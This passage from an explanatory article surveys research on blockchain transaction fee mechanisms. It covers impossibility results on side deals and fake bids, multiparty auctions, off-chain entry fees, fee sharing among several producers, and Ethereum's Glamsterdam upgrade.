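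The second step uses the limit on block space. Suppose the auction accepts a bid of b. Now add users with values slightly above b, more of them than the block can hold. At least one of them, E, is left out. The producer can ignore the other newcomers, let E bid b in place of the original bidder, and build the same block as before. E gains, and the producer loses nothing because its income is always zero. For example, if Ethereum used the highest losing bid as the price and burned all of it, the producer could leave out A and accept B and C at D's bid of 3. C would gain 2 and could share it with the producer.

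Chung, Roughgarden and Shi reached a similar result with Roughgarden's weaker test for side deals. If space is limited, no auction that asks users to bid their true values can satisfy all three requirements, with or without randomness. The result depends on the requirement that the producer follows the rules, because the auction that charges the highest losing bid meets the other two.

In their simplest proof, the winners must be the highest bidders, because otherwise a loser with a higher value could swap bids with a winner. The amount burned can depend only on the number of winners, because otherwise the colluding group would imitate whichever block burned less. When enough users have high values, the block must accept as many as it ever can. Truthful bidding then requires all the winners to pay the highest losing bid, and the producer can raise that price by adding a fake bid.

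Whether an auction can pass all three tests depends on their exact definitions. Chung and colleagues constructed one that does, but it relies on different bidding strategies for different tests. Places in the block are free. Users normally send a coded bid below 1, and the producer picks among these at random. If all the bids are 1 or higher, the producer takes the highest. Users acting together would bid 1 or higher, so the auction passes the side-deal test, but a user acting alone does better with a bid below 1. The auction has no practical use, and it fails if the side-deal test has to use the same bidding strategy as the test for individual users.

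Chung and Shi get around their own theorem by counting the cost of fake bids. On Bitcoin, a user can't withdraw a bid, so a fake bid that loses now may be included in a later block and have to pay. In their burning second-price auction, A and B would each pay C's bid of 5, but the producer would get only 5 of the 10 and the protocol would burn the rest. A fake bid of 7.99 would gain the producer 2.99 now but could cost it 7.99 later. If fake bids are cheaper, or the producer may collude with several users, the auction has to accept fewer transactions, chosen at random. As the cost of a fake bid approaches zero, so does the number of transactions the auction accepts. The approach suits Ethereum less well, because a transaction there may be able to expire after a certain block.

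### Letting the producers compute together

Shi, Chung and Wu (2022), in *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design*, have a group of producers run the auction as a secure multiparty computation, so no individual producer chooses the transactions. Producers can still submit fake bids, but they can't see the other bids first or leave any out.

This makes a simple auction possible. The protocol fixes a price, say 5, picks winners at random among everyone who bids at least 5, and burns the payments. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, the producers have no reason to cheat, and no deal between them and a single user is profitable. A fake bid would only reduce that user's chance of a place, and would cost 5 if it won. These guarantees hold even if the bids leak, so they come from the enforced selection rule rather than from secrecy.

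The auction fails when producers collude with two users. With two places and bids of 10, 8 and 5, A has a 2/3 chance of winning and an expected gain of 3.33. C gains nothing even if it wins, because it would pay its full value. If C stays out, A is certain to win and gains 5. Shi and colleagues prove that when space is limited, no auction run this way can meet the requirements if producers collude with two or more users. Producers also can't earn anything from fees, even with joint computation. Because the winners are random, A is left out a third of the time although it values a place most.

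More is possible if users and producers won't cheat for gains below some small amount ε. Without joint computation, the total utility of everyone involved is then at most about k³ε for a block with k places (ignoring logarithmic factors), however much users value a place. With it, the protocol can add dummy bids to the pool, so that one user's staying out barely improves another's chances. If no value exceeds M and up to c users may collude, the pool needs at least

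c√(kM/2ε)

bids, and never fewer than k. With M = 12, ε = 0.1 and c = 2, a block with two places needs a pool of 22, so three real bidders would each have only a 1 in 11 chance. A block with 200 places needs a pool of only about 220, so the dummy bids would waste little space.

A dishonest majority of the producers could stop the computation. Shi and colleagues argue that the majority wouldn't, because then nobody would earn anything from the block. Their argument covers only one block at a time and omits what the majority might gain in later ones.

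### Entry fees outside the blockchain

The three requirements don't cover every way a producer can profit. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) shows that under EIP-1559 a producer can threaten to leave out anyone who doesn't pay it a separate entry fee. Unlike a side deal that raises the group's total, this fee only moves money from users to the producer. Carrying out the threat costs the producer only the small tips it gives up. The threat works best on users in a hurry, because a user who can wait may find a more lenient producer in the next block.

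Suppose users' values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12, and the base fee is 8. If the block producer charges an entry fee e on top of the base fee, each user pays it with probability (4 − e)/12. The producer earns the most from this fee by setting it at 2, which brings in an average of 1/3 per potential user.

*Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2025) works out which auctions remove this temptation. With a fixed price p, the protocol has to burn the virtual value of that price, which is 2p − 12 in this example. At a price of 8, it burns 4 and the producer keeps 4. An entry fee of e would then lower the producer's average income per user from 16/12 to (16 − e²)/12. But letting the producer keep 4 brings back the side deal with C, in which C pays 8 and the producer returns 3.50.

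If users' bids aren't encrypted and the auction doesn't choose at random, only fixed-price auctions like this one resist entry fees while keeping users and producers honest. They require unlimited space, and the protocol must get the distribution of users' values from somewhere other than the producer. Ganesh and colleagues found randomised auctions that work with limited space, but consider the one they built too complex to be practical. A second-price auction also works if the producer has to choose which bids to include, any fake bids and the minimum price before anyone can decrypt the bids. Even with encryption, no auction can do all this and also resist side deals.

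### Several producers per block

Blockchains with several producers per block also have to divide the fees among them. In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for Leaderless Blockchain Protocols*, Garimidi, Heimbach and Roughgarden (2025) propose that users pay their own bids and the producers share the total equally. Suppose two producers can each include one transaction, and user A bids 10 and user B bids 8. If both producers include A's transaction, A pays only once and each producer gets 5. If one includes A's and the other B's, each gets 9.

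Following the rules is an equilibrium for the producers whatever the users bid, and no other equilibrium is better for any producer. Users still have to guess what to bid, but in equilibrium the accepted transactions are worth at least 63.2% of the maximum on average. The paper also proves that no auction with this equilibrium property can both make truthful bidding a dominant strategy and guarantee a fixed share of the maximum value, and that no auction with the property can always reach the maximum.

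Some of these networks also need validators to pass transactions to one another and sign for them. *Bandwidth Fee Mechanisms for Certified Transaction Dissemination* (2026) examines whether fees can pay for this work. If two validators collude, one can sign with the other's key without sending anything, and the certificate looks the same as an honest one. The paper also uses the theorem of Shi and colleagues to show that a mechanism immune to deals between one validator and users would leave validators with no profit, whatever users bid.

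Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, changes who chooses the transactions in a block. According to Chowdhary's *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (2026), it makes the division of labour between the validators who propose blocks and the specialised builders who assemble them part of the protocol. The test version also raises the block limit to 200 million gas, Ethereum's measure of a transaction's size. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that developers will activate the upgrade on a test network on 15 December 2026 and have not set a date for the main network.

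The impossibility theorems apply to whoever picks the transactions, including builders. Larger blocks should fill up less often, so EIP-1559 would meet all three requirements more often. Larger blocks wouldn't stop a builder from charging an entry fee, because the builder can threaten to exclude users who don't pay even when the block has room for everyone.
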